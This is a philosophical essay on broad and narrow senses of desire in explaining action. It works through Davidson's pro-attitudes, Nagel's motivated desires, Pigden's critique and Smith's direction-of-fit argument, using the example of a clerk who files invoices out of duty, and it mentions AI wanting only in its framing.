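# Broad and narrow senses of desire in explaining action, and what it means to say that an AI wants something

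## How a belief and a pro-attitude explain an action

Philosophers of action usually explain why someone did something by citing a belief and a desire. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants coffee and believes there is some in the pot. This pattern is harder to apply when people do things they have no appetite for. Suppose a clerk spends an hour filing invoices because her supervisor asked her to. The work bores her, and she would stop at once if the supervisor told her not to bother. Most people, including the clerk, would say she doesn't want to file the invoices. But she files them on purpose and in the right order, and when a drawer sticks she finds a way to open it, as people do when they want to get something done.

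Either the clerk wants to file, in some sense of "want" that needs explaining, or people can act on purpose without wanting to do what they do. The same choice comes up when people say that an AI system wants something. They may mean only that the system steadily pursues an outcome, or they may mean much more.

### The primary reason

The usual starting point is "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers held that a person's reasons could not cause anything. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus, and philosophers now often treat the view that reasons are causes as obvious.

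Davidson held that whenever someone does something for a reason, the person has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this particular action is of that kind. He called the pair the *primary reason* for the action, and he also held that the primary reason causes the action. The clerk, on this account, has a pro-attitude towards doing what her supervisor asks, and she believes that filing these invoices is what her supervisor asked. Davidson insisted that the attitude is towards a kind of action because a want is never for one exact event. For example, turning on a light in any of countless ways, at slightly different moments, would satisfy a wish to have it on.

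In Davidson's best-known example, a man comes home, flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason, that he wanted to turn on the light, explains why he flipped the switch. It does not explain why he alerted the prowler, even though that was the same event, because nothing he wanted or believed involved a prowler. So a reason explains an action only under the descriptions under which the person acted intentionally.

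Ferrero points out in *Intention* that the example leaves a gap. An electrician flips a switch purely to test a circuit. She foresees that the room will light up but does not care whether it does. On Davidson's account, she tests the circuit intentionally, but the account does not settle whether she also lights the room intentionally.

Much of Davidson's 1963 paper depends on a further distinction, between having a reason and acting because of it. Suppose the clerk also wants to hide a mistake she made on one of the invoices. Either motive would make sense of the filing, but perhaps only one of them led her to do it. In Davidson's own example, you may want to poison Charles to save him pain and also want him out of the way, and you may be wrong about which motive moved you. If there is a fact for you to be wrong about, then explaining an action takes more than showing that it fits the person's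 attitudes.

Davidson held that the reason which explains an action is the one that caused it. The philosopher A. I. Melden had held instead that we explain an action by placing it in its setting. For example, when a driver approaching a turn raises his arm, knowing that he ought to signal and how to do it, his raising it in that setting is signalling. Davidson replied that this shows the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. As Speaks (2004) observes in his notes on Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the main argument for the causal claim is that no real alternative exists, which makes the argument only as strong as the case against each rival.

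Causation is not enough, however. Davidson later imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold slips. His belief and his want caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. The attitudes have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson gave up hope of saying what that way is without circularity. His account therefore gives a necessary condition for acting for a reason, but not a sufficient one. The necessary condition is enough to show that if the clerk files for a reason, she has a pro-attitude that led her to do it.

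### Why Davidson made the class so wide

Davidson's "pro attitudes" include "desires, wantings, urges, promptings, and a great variety of moral views", as well as aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, social conventions, and public and private goals and values. They range from lifelong traits, such as love of children, to a passing fancy that prompts a single act. An agent can have a pro attitude toward an action without thinking it worthwhile. Davidson wrote that a man may have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint without ever believing that it would be worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

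Davidson had good reason to define pro-attitudes broadly, because his thesis covers every action done for a reason, and a single motive outside the class would refute it. He didn't need to sort the motives within the class. Claustrophobia explains why a man leaves a party, since people want to get away from what they fear. Jealousy and greed also explain actions by indicating some pro-attitude that, with a suitable belief, makes sense of what the person did. We can often tell that such an attitude is present without knowing which one it is. If James goes to church intending to please his mother, he must have some pro-attitude towards pleasing her, but he may enjoy it, think it right, or feel that he owes it to her. Similarly, when a clerk does as her supervisor asked, her colleagues can see that something inclines her to do it, but it could be loyalty, habit, fear for her job, or a view about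 what employees ought to do.

Using "want" in place of "pro-attitude" causes confusion because "want" has two senses. Davidson used both on a single page. He first remarked that saying "I wanted to" tends to exclude some other pro-attitudes, such as a sense of duty. A few lines later he found it "not unnatural" to treat wanting as the genus to which all pro-attitudes belong. The clerk who files from duty does not want to file in the first sense, but she does in the second, in which anyone who does something on purpose wants to do it.

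In the *thin sense of desire*, an agent desires whatever it intentionally pursues, regardless of which state moves it. A clerk who files invoices on purpose and for a reason therefore desires to file them. A *substantive sense* is any sense in which desire is one particular kind of state, so that an agent can act intentionally without it. For example, if desiring something means finding it appealing (the attraction sense), a parent who sits through a school meeting purely because she judges that she ought to be there has no desire to attend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that philosophers still dispute whether the pro-attitudes are fundamentally one mental state or many. Some hold that "true desires" are only one of the states that can start an action, and that a judgement of what is good or obligatory can also start one.

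Davidson recognized that citing a pro-attitude can add very little to an explanation. When people answer "Why did you do it?" with "For no reason", he took them to mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it, a want we can infer from the mere fact that they acted intentionally. But in the same paper he denied that wants explain actions in the nearly empty way that solubility explains dissolving. We define solubility by a single test, whereas a desire, he argued, has other signs, including the feelings that express it and actions other than the ones it gives a reason for. This reply works well for a craving, but it is less clear what the other signs would be for the clerk, who might or might not feel guilty if she left the invoices on the desk.

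### A term from the theory of value

The term "pro-attitude" predates Davidson. Wolfsdorf (2020), in *Pro-Attitude*, traces it to British philosophers of the 1930s and 1940s who were trying to say what "good" means. W. D. Ross's *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his Gifford lectures, gives some of the background. Ross thought that people call a thing good only when they have a "favourable attitude" towards it, but that they are not reporting that attitude. If "this is good" meant "I approve of this", a person who called a thing good would not be contradicting someone who called it bad, since both reports could be true. Yet the two plainly mean to contradict each other. On Ross's view, a speaker who calls a thing good *expresses* a favourable attitude and *asserts* something about the object.

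A. C. Ewing used the term "pro attitude" in a theory of value. In a 1948 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, he analysed "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude" and "bad" as the fitting object of an "anti attitude", which included dislike, disapproval and avoidance. In 1963 Davidson brought the term into the theory of action and used it for whatever moves people to act.

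Wolfsdorf thinks the term "pro-attitude" was defective from the start because an attitude can be "pro" in two senses. It can be *conative*, which means being drawn to do or get something, or *evaluative*. His model for the first is wanting, and for the second, liking. He adds that some supposed pro-attitudes, such as hope, are neither. The word "jade" has one clear meaning even though it covers two natural kinds of mineral, but in his view "pro-attitude" has no single meaning.

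Ewing's list supports him, since disliking a thing and avoiding it can each occur without the other. People like old songs that they have no inclination to play, and the clerk is inclined to file invoices that she does not like. Davidson can partly answer the charge, because he counted values, principles and the rest as pro-attitudes only in so far as we can read them as attitudes "directed toward actions of a certain kind", which excludes a liking that inclines nobody to act. The charge still serves as a warning that the clerk can have a pro-attitude that leads her to file without regarding the filing with any favour, and the word "pro" makes this easy to overlook.

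### Pro-attitudes as evaluations

Davidson later moved some way towards the evaluative side. In "Intending" (1978), he considered a cook who adds sage to a stew to improve the taste. If we lay out the cook's reasons as an argument, the belief gives one premise, that adding sage will improve the taste. Davidson expressed the desire as a second premise, the value judgement "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". He did not use "The cook wants to improve the taste", because it describes the desire rather than expressing it, or "The cook improves the taste", because nothing of interest follows from it together with the first premise. He generalised that all pro-attitudes "may be expressed by value judgements that are at least implicit".

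Davidson read a want as a *prima facie* judgement that an action is desirable in so far as it has some feature. A want cannot be a judgement that every action of some kind is desirable, because someone may want to eat something sweet and want not to eat poison, and one piece of candy may be both sweet and poisonous. The person would then have to conclude that eating the candy is both desirable and undesirable. To act, a person also needs an *all-out* judgement that this action is desirable without qualification.

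Davidson then used the all-out judgement to fix a problem in his 1963 account. There he had treated "the intention with which" someone acted as a way of redescribing the action, not as a state of mind. But a man can intend to build a squirrel house and never start, which leaves no action to redescribe. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, explains why the problem extends to cases where the man does act: if intending is a real state when he does nothing, it would be very odd for it to play no part when he starts building. Davidson concluded that an intention is an all-out judgement in favour of some future action of one's own, made in the light of what one believes about the future. Wanting to do something does not require that judgement. Davidson wanted to go to London the following week but did not intend to, because the trip would interfere with other things he wanted more.

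The 1978 essay also makes the vocabulary a little clearer by using "pro attitude" as the general term. In Davidson's considered classification, wants are one kind of pro-attitude, alongside principles, prejudices, felt duties and obligations. He does grant that we want whatever we intend to do "in some very broad sense of want", which is the thin sense.

The evaluative turn fits badly with the example of the man who drinks a can of paint. On Davidson's 1963 account, the man could drink the paint without believing, even as he drank, that it was worth doing. On the 1978 account, drinking it intentionally involves an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Davidson softened the conflict in a footnote, asking readers to give the word "judgement" no weight. Someone who wants a thing need not literally judge it good, he said, and perhaps only "holds" that it has some positive characteristic.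 This accommodates the paint drinker, but "holding desirable" may then mean as little as "wanting" did. For example, the bored clerk counts as holding the filing desirable, all out, on the evidence that she is filing.

In a later essay, Davidson seems to describe pro-attitudes differently again. He wrote that someone might be so constituted that believing an act will crush a snail gives him a tendency to do it, and that by a pro-attitude he means a disposition of this sort. *Davidson on Pro-Attitudes* (2008), a blog post that compares this passage with "Intending", objects that a bare disposition makes behaviour intelligible, much as salt's molecular structure makes its dissolving intelligible, but doesn't make it reasonable. An evaluation, by contrast, shows what the person saw in the act but leaves open why seeing it moved him.

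### Humean dispositions or commitments to value

Myers (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Paul Hurley*, distinguishes two ideas named after David Hume. The Humean theory of motivation is that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so a pro-attitude is always necessary. The Humean account of pro-attitudes is that they are little more than dispositions to act on one's beliefs in certain ways, and that value judgements express them. Myers thinks Davidson accepted the first idea and rejected the second.

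Myers's main example is chess. If wanting to win is a disposition to do whatever one believes will raise the chance of winning, then a player who wants to win should feel some pull towards weak opponents. But if she thinks she has reason to win only because trying to win develops her skill, she may feel no such pull. Myers concludes that pro-attitudes are sensitive to what people believe about their reasons, and that, as a system, they aim to get questions of value right. Ludwig, who defends the Humean reading, can reply that the player's real pro-attitude is towards developing her skill and that winning matters to her as a means. Myers answers that the same question then arises about developing her skill. This does not seem decisive, since a Humean may say that the chain simply ends in a disposition with a rather specific object.

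Hurley agrees with Myers that Davidson was not a Humean about pro-attitudes, but disagrees with him about how value judgements relate to them. On Myers's reading, value judgements are separate from pro-attitudes and influence them. Hurley holds that they are part of pro-attitudes, so that having a pro-attitude involves being committed to the desirability of its object as well as being disposed to act. He takes inspiration from Aristotle and Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* Davidson often cited.

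The stew and sweet examples in "Intending" support Hurley's reading, and the snail example supports Ludwig's. Myers concedes that Davidson sometimes wrote as if the Humean account still influenced him. The clerk has a pro-attitude on all three readings, but the readings differ over what it is. For Ludwig, it is a state that influences her estimates of what is worth doing and, through them, her intentions. If Myers is right, it would typically lapse when an instruction served none of the reasons she sees for following instructions, for example if a printing error led her supervisor to hand her a stack of blank sheets. On Hurley's view, it commits her to there being something desirable about doing as she was asked, which is more than the thin sense requires but much less than finding the work appealing.

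### Ends, means and desires in the background

Two further distinctions partly solve the puzzle about the clerk by showing how she could want to file, even in a substantive sense, without any sign of it in her mood.

A *final desire* is a desire for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental desire* is a desire for something as a means. One desire can be of both kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls the first kind "intrinsic", gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. The clerk may want to file these invoices only as a means to her wages. When she says she has no wish to file them, she may be denying only a final desire.

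The other distinction concerns whether a desire is active. Nora, who wants tea now and keeps thinking of it, has an *occurrent* desire. Ben, who has wanted new skates for two months and seldom thinks of them, has a *standing* one. Standing desires seem to explain some things. For example, a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter catches Nora's eye because she has wanted all along to know what teas are available. Some philosophers nonetheless count standing desires as mere dispositions to produce real ones. People also don't always act on their occurrent desires. A person can long for bed while making breakfast. So the clerk at the cabinet may feel only a longing to go home while acting on a standing desire to keep her job, which she doesn't notice. Her feelings are therefore poor evidence about what she wants.

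Most real clerks probably fit one of these descriptions, but we can imagine one who fits none of them. Suppose she has already resigned, her last wages are in the bank, and she will never see the supervisor again. She does not care whether the office runs smoothly. She stays and files the invoices because she said she would. On Davidson's scheme, she has a pro-attitude towards keeping her word, and hence a desire to file in the thin sense. Thomas Nagel argues that some desires follow trivially from the fact that a person acted. His argument concerns whether a desire like hers is a further state or only another way of saying that the promise moved her.

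## Does it follow trivially that we desire whatever we pursue?

On Davidson's scheme, the clerk who stays to file invoices only because she promised has a desire to file them. We can reach that verdict without asking her anything, by a short argument:

(1) To desire G is to be in whatever state, together with one's beliefs, moves one to pursue G.

(2) To adopt G as an end is to be moved to pursue G.

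(3) So whoever adopts G as an end desires G.

The argument is valid apart from one detail. Premise (2) leaves out people who adopt an end but never act on it, like the man who never built his squirrel house. We can include him by reading "moved" loosely enough to cover being ready to act.

The conclusion comes almost entirely from premise (1), which is a decision about how to use the word "desire", not a finding about people. If a town council decided to call anything that gets a person to work a "vehicle", including a pair of feet, it would follow that everyone who gets to work has a vehicle, but the council would have learned nothing about how people travel. If we replaced (1) with the attraction sense, (3) would no longer follow, and the clerk, who finds nothing appealing in the filing, would be a counterexample to it, even though nothing about the clerk had changed.

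It is also hard to say what would refute (3). If psychologists found that promises move people by a mechanism quite unlike hunger or ambition, anyone who accepts (1) would call that mechanism a desire too. Since no finding about the mechanism could count against (3), none can support it either.

In the thin sense of desire, (3) is still true, and it is harmless as long as everyone keeps to that sense. People go wrong when they establish (3) in the thin sense and then use it in a substantive one. "You filed them, so you must have wanted to" is a truism if it means only that something moved the clerk to file. The claim that she was pleasing herself all along needs evidence, which the three steps above don't provide.

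### Nagel's motivated and unmotivated desires

Thomas Nagel made a related point in two paragraphs of *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden argues that this passage has had an enormous and undeserved influence on moral philosophy.

Nagel asked whether the thought that an act will help someone else, or help oneself years from now, can move a person to act. A Humean answers that it can move only people who already want the result. In Pigden's illustration of the Humean view, the belief that there is ice cream in the fridge gives a reason to act only to people who want ice cream. If all reasons work this way, the fact that a stranger is in pain gives you a reason to help only if you happen to care, and a callous person who walks past has made no mistake. Nagel thought the callous person does make a mistake, so he had to deal with the apparent truism that whoever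 acts must want something.

He began by dividing desires according to how they arise. An *unmotivated desire* comes over us, as hunger does. It has causes, such as a lack of food, but we don't arrive at it by thinking. We have a *motivated desire* because of something else we want, believe or have decided. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, gives the example of someone who feels hungry, believes there is no food in the house, and so wants to go shopping. The labels are a little misleading, since an unmotivated desire like hunger can still motivate people.

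Pigden adds two qualifications. First, a motivated desire need not be a desire for a means to something else. Someone who wants a good time tonight may want to go to the movies because going would itself be a good time. Second, the desire that one piece of deliberation starts from may be the result of earlier deliberation. The same person may want a good time only because he has been gloomy all week, so whether a desire counts as unmotivated can depend on how far back we look.

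Nagel granted that a desire underlies every intentional act, if we count motivated desires. But he pointed out that whatever explains a motivated desire also explains the action. In *Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper considers an applicant taking the law school admission test. She wants to take it, but this hardly explains why she does. She takes it because she wants to go to law school and believes that law schools require it. Once we know that, we can drop the desire to take the test without losing any of the explanation.

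In this example, the motivated desire arises from another desire, for law school. Nagel thought it far from obvious that there must always be another desire. Perhaps the explanation sometimes ends with a belief, for instance that an act will make one happier in future. A Humean will say that the person must then also desire her future happiness. Nagel agreed, but held that this desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". We credit her with the desire because the prospect of happiness moved her. The desire is a necessary condition of her being moved, "but only a logically necessary condition", and it need not cause or contribute to her being moved. In the same way, the clerk's promise moves her to file, so we may say that she desires to keep her word. According to Nagel, we cannot infer from this whether that desire helped cause her to go to the cabinet.

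If the desire didn't bring the clerk to the cabinet, something else must have. Piper answers on Nagel's behalf that events such as believing, considering and recognizing a reason may be enough. The chapter also distinguishes several things that a motivated desire could be. It could be a mere manner of speaking, a real mental event that the person's judgement produces but that has no further effect, or a real event that helps to produce the action, though only because an effective judgement produced it. In this last case, the clerk's desire to keep her word does help bring her to the cabinet, but her judgement that she owes it to the supervisor produces that desire.

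Piper raises two difficulties for Nagel. First, if the mere occurrence of a judgement moves people, a foolish judgement can move them as well as a sound one, so Nagel has not yet connected a judgement's power to move someone with its being rational. Second, the clerk has known about her promise all day, so something must explain why she starts filing at two o'clock. Davidson faced a similar question about a driver who signals a turn, and he answered that the event that caused the signal was the driver's noticing the turn coming up. Perhaps the clerk notices the clock. Nagel could welcome this answer, since noticing is much more like believing than like wanting. But Davidson also thought that more or less fixed purposes and desires give direction to an activity such as driving, and without something of that sort, a glance at the clock would not get the clerk to start filing.

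### From Foot to Dancy

The British philosopher Philippa Foot took up Nagel's point in a 1972 paper on reasons and desires. She considered a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. Foot agreed that he wants to avoid being hungry, but said that "desire" in this use "indicates a motivational direction and nothing more". She argued that a desire of that kind cannot be the basis of his reason for shopping. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she still credited Nagel with showing that prudence on its own can motivate. She also applied the point to people who do what is right because they think it right. On Pigden's reading of Foot, they do want to do the right thing, but saying so only restates why they acted.

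John McDowell used Foot's agreement with Nagel against her. Foot had held that moral requirements are hypothetical imperatives, meaning that they give reasons only to people with suitable desires. In "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978), McDowell considered someone who acts because he thinks the act will be in his interest. We may be able to understand what he saw in the act from his view of the facts alone. We also credit him with a desire for his own future happiness, but McDowell called this step "simply consequential", in the sense that we take it only because we already accept that his own interest was his reason. A *consequentially ascribed desire* is one that we credit to an agent only because it follows from the fact that some consideration moved her.

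McDowell argued that if prudent people can act on their view of the facts alone, so can virtuous people. He held that nobody can fully share a virtuous person's view of a situation and yet see no reason to act as virtue requires. Foot gave up her claim about hypothetical imperatives partly because of his criticisms. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (2022) defends his view that moral reasons don't depend on desires, and explores his idea that moral requirements "silence" competing considerations rather than merely outweighing them. But Pigden finds no argument in McDowell's 1978 paper, apart from Nagel's, for the claim that beliefs alone can move people to act.

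Jonathan Dancy went much further than Nagel, Foot and McDowell, who all allowed that some desires motivate action and so could say that people go to the fridge because they are hungry. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy denied that any desire motivates action. He thought that an agent is moved by a pair of beliefs, one about how things are and one about how they will be once she has acted. The clerk believes that the invoices are on the desk and that, if she files them, she will have kept her word. On this view, her desire is just her being moved by the gap between the two. According to Pigden, Dancy applied Nagel's reasoning twice, to the desire for the end and to the desire to perform the act, and acknowledged that he offered no explicit argument for the resulting "pure theory". The theory therefore depends very heavily on two paragraphs of Nagel's.

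Dancy offered more of an argument in *Practical Reality* (2000), which Tanyi (2013), in *Pure Cognitivism and Beyond*, reconstructs roughly as follows. When we explain an action, we cite what motivated the agent. We can't cite the agent's being motivated, because that needs explaining just as the action does. Nobody has a desire without being motivated, so to desire is to be motivated. Desire is therefore part of what we are trying to explain, and what explains it must be belief. Tanyi describes the desire in Nagel's argument as a "mere logical ghost", whereas in Dancy's later argument desire is a real state, but one that consists in being motivated and so can't be what motivates the agent.

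Tanyi objects that Dancy infers identity from entailment. Even if every desire came with motivation, it would not follow that desire and motivation are the same thing. Perhaps they always occur together because desire produces motivation, as Humeans hold.

Tanyi also doubts that every desire comes with motivation, and borrows an example from Daniel Friedrich. Harry wants Paula to fall in love with him without his doing anything to bring it about. Buying her flowers would spoil what he wants, so he has no motivation to buy them or to take any other step. Dancy suggested that when people have desires they cannot act on, their frustration shows that some motivation is present. But Harry chose his own restriction and need not feel frustrated by it. Someone might reply that Harry would act if he came to believe he could do so without spoiling things. Tanyi answers that if we may change a person's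 beliefs this freely, we will have to say that Gandhi was motivated to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable.

The example seems to me to count against Dancy's identification of desire with motivation. It does not count against the three-step argument, whose conclusion is that people desire what they pursue, whether or not they also desire things they do not pursue.

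In *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, Darwall (2003) thinks that Dancy's disagreement with the Humeans is partly verbal. Dancy grants that desire is a necessary part of whatever led to the action, and denies only that it motivated the action. By a "motivating reason" Dancy means the consideration on which the agent acted, such as the clerk's promise. Michael Smith, who defends the Humean theory, means the psychological states that explain an action by its goal. Each could accept much of the other's view by translating it into his own terms. Darwall suspects that a real difference remains, because behaviour can be directed at a goal without being done for a reason. The clerk not only steers the invoices towards the cabinet but also takes her promise to count in favour of filing them, and Darwall credits Dancy with not overlooking this.

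### Why a desire that follows from an action can still cause it

Pigden believes that all these philosophers rely on a bad inference. His reconstruction of Nagel's reasoning can be applied to the clerk. She files because she believes that by filing she will keep her word. It is a conceptual truth that anyone who acts on such a belief desires the result, so she desires to keep her word. On this reasoning, mentioning the desire therefore adds nothing to what we had already said, and we need not suppose that the desire caused anything.

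For the sake of argument, Pigden accepts everything except the last step. He compares that step with an inference about a man called John. If John is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, but nobody would conclude from this that his parents played no part in producing him. "Son" means someone whom parents produced, so when we call John a son, we in effect mention a cause of his existence.

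A scar is perhaps an even plainer case. A scar is a mark left by a wound, so if a sailor has a scar on his hand, we can infer that he once had a wound there. The wound is logically necessary for the scar, and it also caused the scar. Similarly, if acting on a belief entails having a desire, we cannot conclude that there is less to having a desire. Pigden thinks the entailment would instead mean that there is more to acting on a belief than Nagel supposed.

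Davidson had answered a closely related argument, which became known as the logical-connection argument, in 1963. Melden and others held that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a person's reason cannot cause her action because the two are not logically distinct. Speaks separates three versions of this argument.

One version of the argument that reasons can't be causes is that giving a reason only redescribes the action, which leaves one event where causation needs two. Davidson replied that we often describe an event by mentioning its cause. For example, calling a man's injury a burn redescribes the injury, but the injury and what burned him are still different things. Another version is that the reason is logically related to the action. Davidson asked what the relation could be, since "I wanted to turn on the light" does not entail "I flipped the switch".

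The remaining version is that causal truths are always empirical, whereas the link between reasons and actions is a matter of meaning. Davidson replied that a true causal statement can also be analytic, or true by virtue of its meaning. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B", which gives us "The cause of B caused B". This sentence is analytic, yet B still had a cause. Whether a causal statement is analytic depends on how we describe the events, while its truth depends on which events they are. Davidson later extended the point to emotions. Hume had claimed that a person who is proud of having a beautiful house is proud partly because she believes that she has one. Davidson thought it could be a necessary truth that a state described as pride of that kind has that cause.

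But Davidson's reply does not by itself refute Nagel. Melden thought the logical connection ruled out causation, whereas Nagel said only that "nothing follows" from it about what the desire does, which is compatible with the desire being a cause. Philosophers in the audience raised a similar objection when Pigden presented his paper at Reading in 2006. Perhaps Nagel meant only to stop Humeans from proving, by appeal to the meaning of "desire", that beliefs cannot move people without help from a desire. He may not have meant to prove that they can.

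Pigden gives two answers, the first being that this would not be enough for Nagel's purposes. Nothing in the concept of a pig rules out flight, but pigs can't fly. Likewise, our concepts might allow for people who can be moved by beliefs alone, even if human psychology doesn't. To show that the callous person is making a mistake, Nagel needs beliefs that can actually move someone who lacks the corresponding desire.

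Pigden also answers that Nagel cannot establish even the modest conclusion without assuming that "desire" is not a causal concept. Suppose that desiring something partly consists in having a causal disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Then in granting that everyone who acts on a belief has a desire, Nagel also grants that they have this disposition. He could avoid this by specifying that the desire is merely consequential and not causal, but then he would be assuming what he wanted to show, and the rest of his argument would be unnecessary.

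I think Pigden is right that we cannot conclude that a desire plays no part in causing an action just because the desire follows from a description of the action. But some things that follow in this way do play no part. When a married man dies, it follows that his wife is a widow, but her being a widow did not help cause his death. Nagel's view requires the clerk's desire to be like the widowhood, while Pigden's requires it to be like the wound. The entailment looks the same in both cases, so which of them is right depends on what we mean by "desire".

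To find out what people ordinarily mean by "desire", Pigden gave a questionnaire to 65 first-year students at Oxford Brookes University and 74 at the University of Otago. In one question, Alice flips a switch, believing that this will turn on the light. About 72% at Oxford Brookes and 89% at Otago agreed that a desire for the light to be on caused her to flip it. In another, Stalin orders the stout Khrushchev to dance vigorously, and Khrushchev obeys for fear of arrest. About 85% of both groups said that a desire not to be arrested and shot caused him to dance.

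The last question was about two traffic police who both think it wrong to take bribes. Simon takes one and Soraya refuses. The students were asked whether Simon accepted because his desire for money was stronger than his desire to do his duty, and whether Soraya refused because her desire to do her duty was stronger. Here 66% and 71% agreed. The students seem to treat desires as causes most of the time, but the questions made this easy by naming a desire and asking whether it was the cause. Soraya most resembles the clerk, and fewer students agreed on her question than on any other. But that question also asked them to accept several claims at once, so it is hard to know which of them the doubters rejected. In any case, as Pigden says, the survey concerns how people conceive of desires, and it cannot establish what desires are.

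### Which state did the moving

In the thin sense, at least, Pigden wins this argument by definition. Premise (1) defines a desire as whatever state moves the agent, so a thin desire cannot be idle. But this damages Nagel's position less than it seems to, because the definition leaves open which state moves the agent. If a detective establishes that a death was a murder, it follows that there was a murderer who caused the death, but not that anyone was in the house besides the guests she already knows about. Similarly, something moved the clerk, and in the thin sense we may call it a desire, but it could still be her belief that she owes it to her supervisor to file the invoices.

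According to Tanyi, a Humean theory of motivation has to claim that desire is part of what moves the agent, that it is a real state, and that it is distinct from belief. If we assume that some state of the clerk moved her, premise (1) guarantees that her desire is real and that it helped to move her. It doesn't show that the desire is distinct from her beliefs, which is the claim Nagel most needed to resist. Dancy would reject even the assumption that a state of the clerk moved her, because in his considered view the situation we face motivates us, rather than a state of ourselves.

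Pigden does not use "desire" in the thin sense, and he doubts that acting on a belief entails having a desire. He thinks of a desire as the basis of a group of dispositions. Someone who really wants to whistle while he works is disposed to whistle, and also to get rid of chewing gum or a gag that would stop him. Pigden thinks we can conceive of a person who does one thing because she believes it will bring about some result, yet has no tendency to do anything else she believes would bring it about. He thinks this would be weird, and perhaps deeply irrational. Such a person would act on a belief without having a desire in his sense. He therefore agrees with Nagel that acting without a desire is conceptually possible, though he does not think Nagel's argument proves it.

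Davidson had argued that desires have signs other than the actions they explain, but it was hard to say what those signs would be in the clerk's case. On Pigden's account, we can look at what she would do if the drawer jammed or the supervisor moved the files to another room. If she would find a way to finish, she has a desire to keep her word in Pigden's sense, even though the work bores her. If she would drop the invoices at the first difficulty and feel no inclination to try anything else, she may not have one. The three-step argument doesn't distinguish these cases, since she is filing on purpose in both.

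Even if the clerk would go to the other room, we would not know what kind of state she was in, because a judgement that she ought to keep her promise could make her as persistent as a craving would. *Desire, Judgment, and Reason* (Hurley 2007) develops a view that Nagel described at the start of his book and then passed over. On this view all motivation involves desire, but desires are not simply given to us before we start to reason. We can assess them as we assess beliefs, as Warren Quinn, Joseph Raz and T. M. Scanlon have argued in different ways. The clerk's desire to keep her word could then be both a cause of her filing and a response to the reason her promise gives her. Nagel could have held that the callous person is making a mistake without arguing that any desire plays no part in motivating us.

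The clerk filed the invoices because she had promised to, so we may infer that she desired, in the thin sense, to keep her word. We cannot tell from this whether a state separate from her beliefs moved her, or whether what moved her was an urge, a habit or a judgement about what she owed.

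## Can the thin sense of desire still explain anything?

If a colleague asks why the clerk filed the invoices, we might answer that she wanted to. If we mean "wanted" in the thin sense, he seems to learn only that something moved her to file them, which he could already see. Yet many philosophers use "desire" in roughly this sense and expect it to help explain action. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a short guide to the literature, notes that "desire" is often used technically to mean just a mental state that motivates.

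The case for this usage starts from the difference between pursuing a result and merely producing it. When the clerk files the invoices, she clears the desk, keeps her word, fills the bottom drawer and wears down the carpet slightly. She is pursuing only some of these results. When we say which ones, we make a claim about what she would have done if the afternoon had gone differently, and that claim could be wrong.

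### Smith's argument from goals

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, built the best-known defence of the broad notion on the idea of having a goal, and he restated it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). The argument concerns *motivating reasons*, the psychological states that explain what someone did, as opposed to considerations that would justify it. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives the example of someone standing on another person's foot. He has a normative reason to get off. His motivating reason for staying is that he wants to hurt the person and believes that this hurts. Smith's argument runs:

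(A) To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.

(B) To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.

(C) To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

(D) So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a desire.

Premise (A) is plausible because beliefs alone don't determine what a person will do. Sinhababu (2008) observes in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that two people with the same beliefs may act very differently if they want different things. The clerk's belief that the cabinet is by the window explains why she walks to the window only if she has a goal that involves the cabinet.

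Premise (B) relies on *direction of fit*, the contrast between states that should match the world and states that the world should match. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, the usual illustration, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If butter is on the man's list but he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. A desire resembles the shopper's list, and a belief resembles the detective's record.

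Smith tried to replace this metaphor with a difference in what beliefs and desires tend to do. He wrote that when a person has a perception with the content that not-p, a belief that p "tends to go ...", while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes her to bring p about (quoted and then criticized in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the clerk believes that the invoices are in the cabinet and then sees them on the desk, she normally stops believing it. But if she wanted them in the cabinet, she still wants them there, and she picks them up.

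A desire of this kind need not feel like anything, and the person need not think about it. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, recalls a view that he and Philip Pettit published in 1990. On that view, someone who helps a person in need attends to the need, while his desire to help stays in the background and, together with his belief, causes him to act. Likewise, the clerk can think only of her promise and still have a desire in Smith's sense. Smith also counts great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents, because he regards the innate drives that connect perception with movement as a primitive form of desire and belief.

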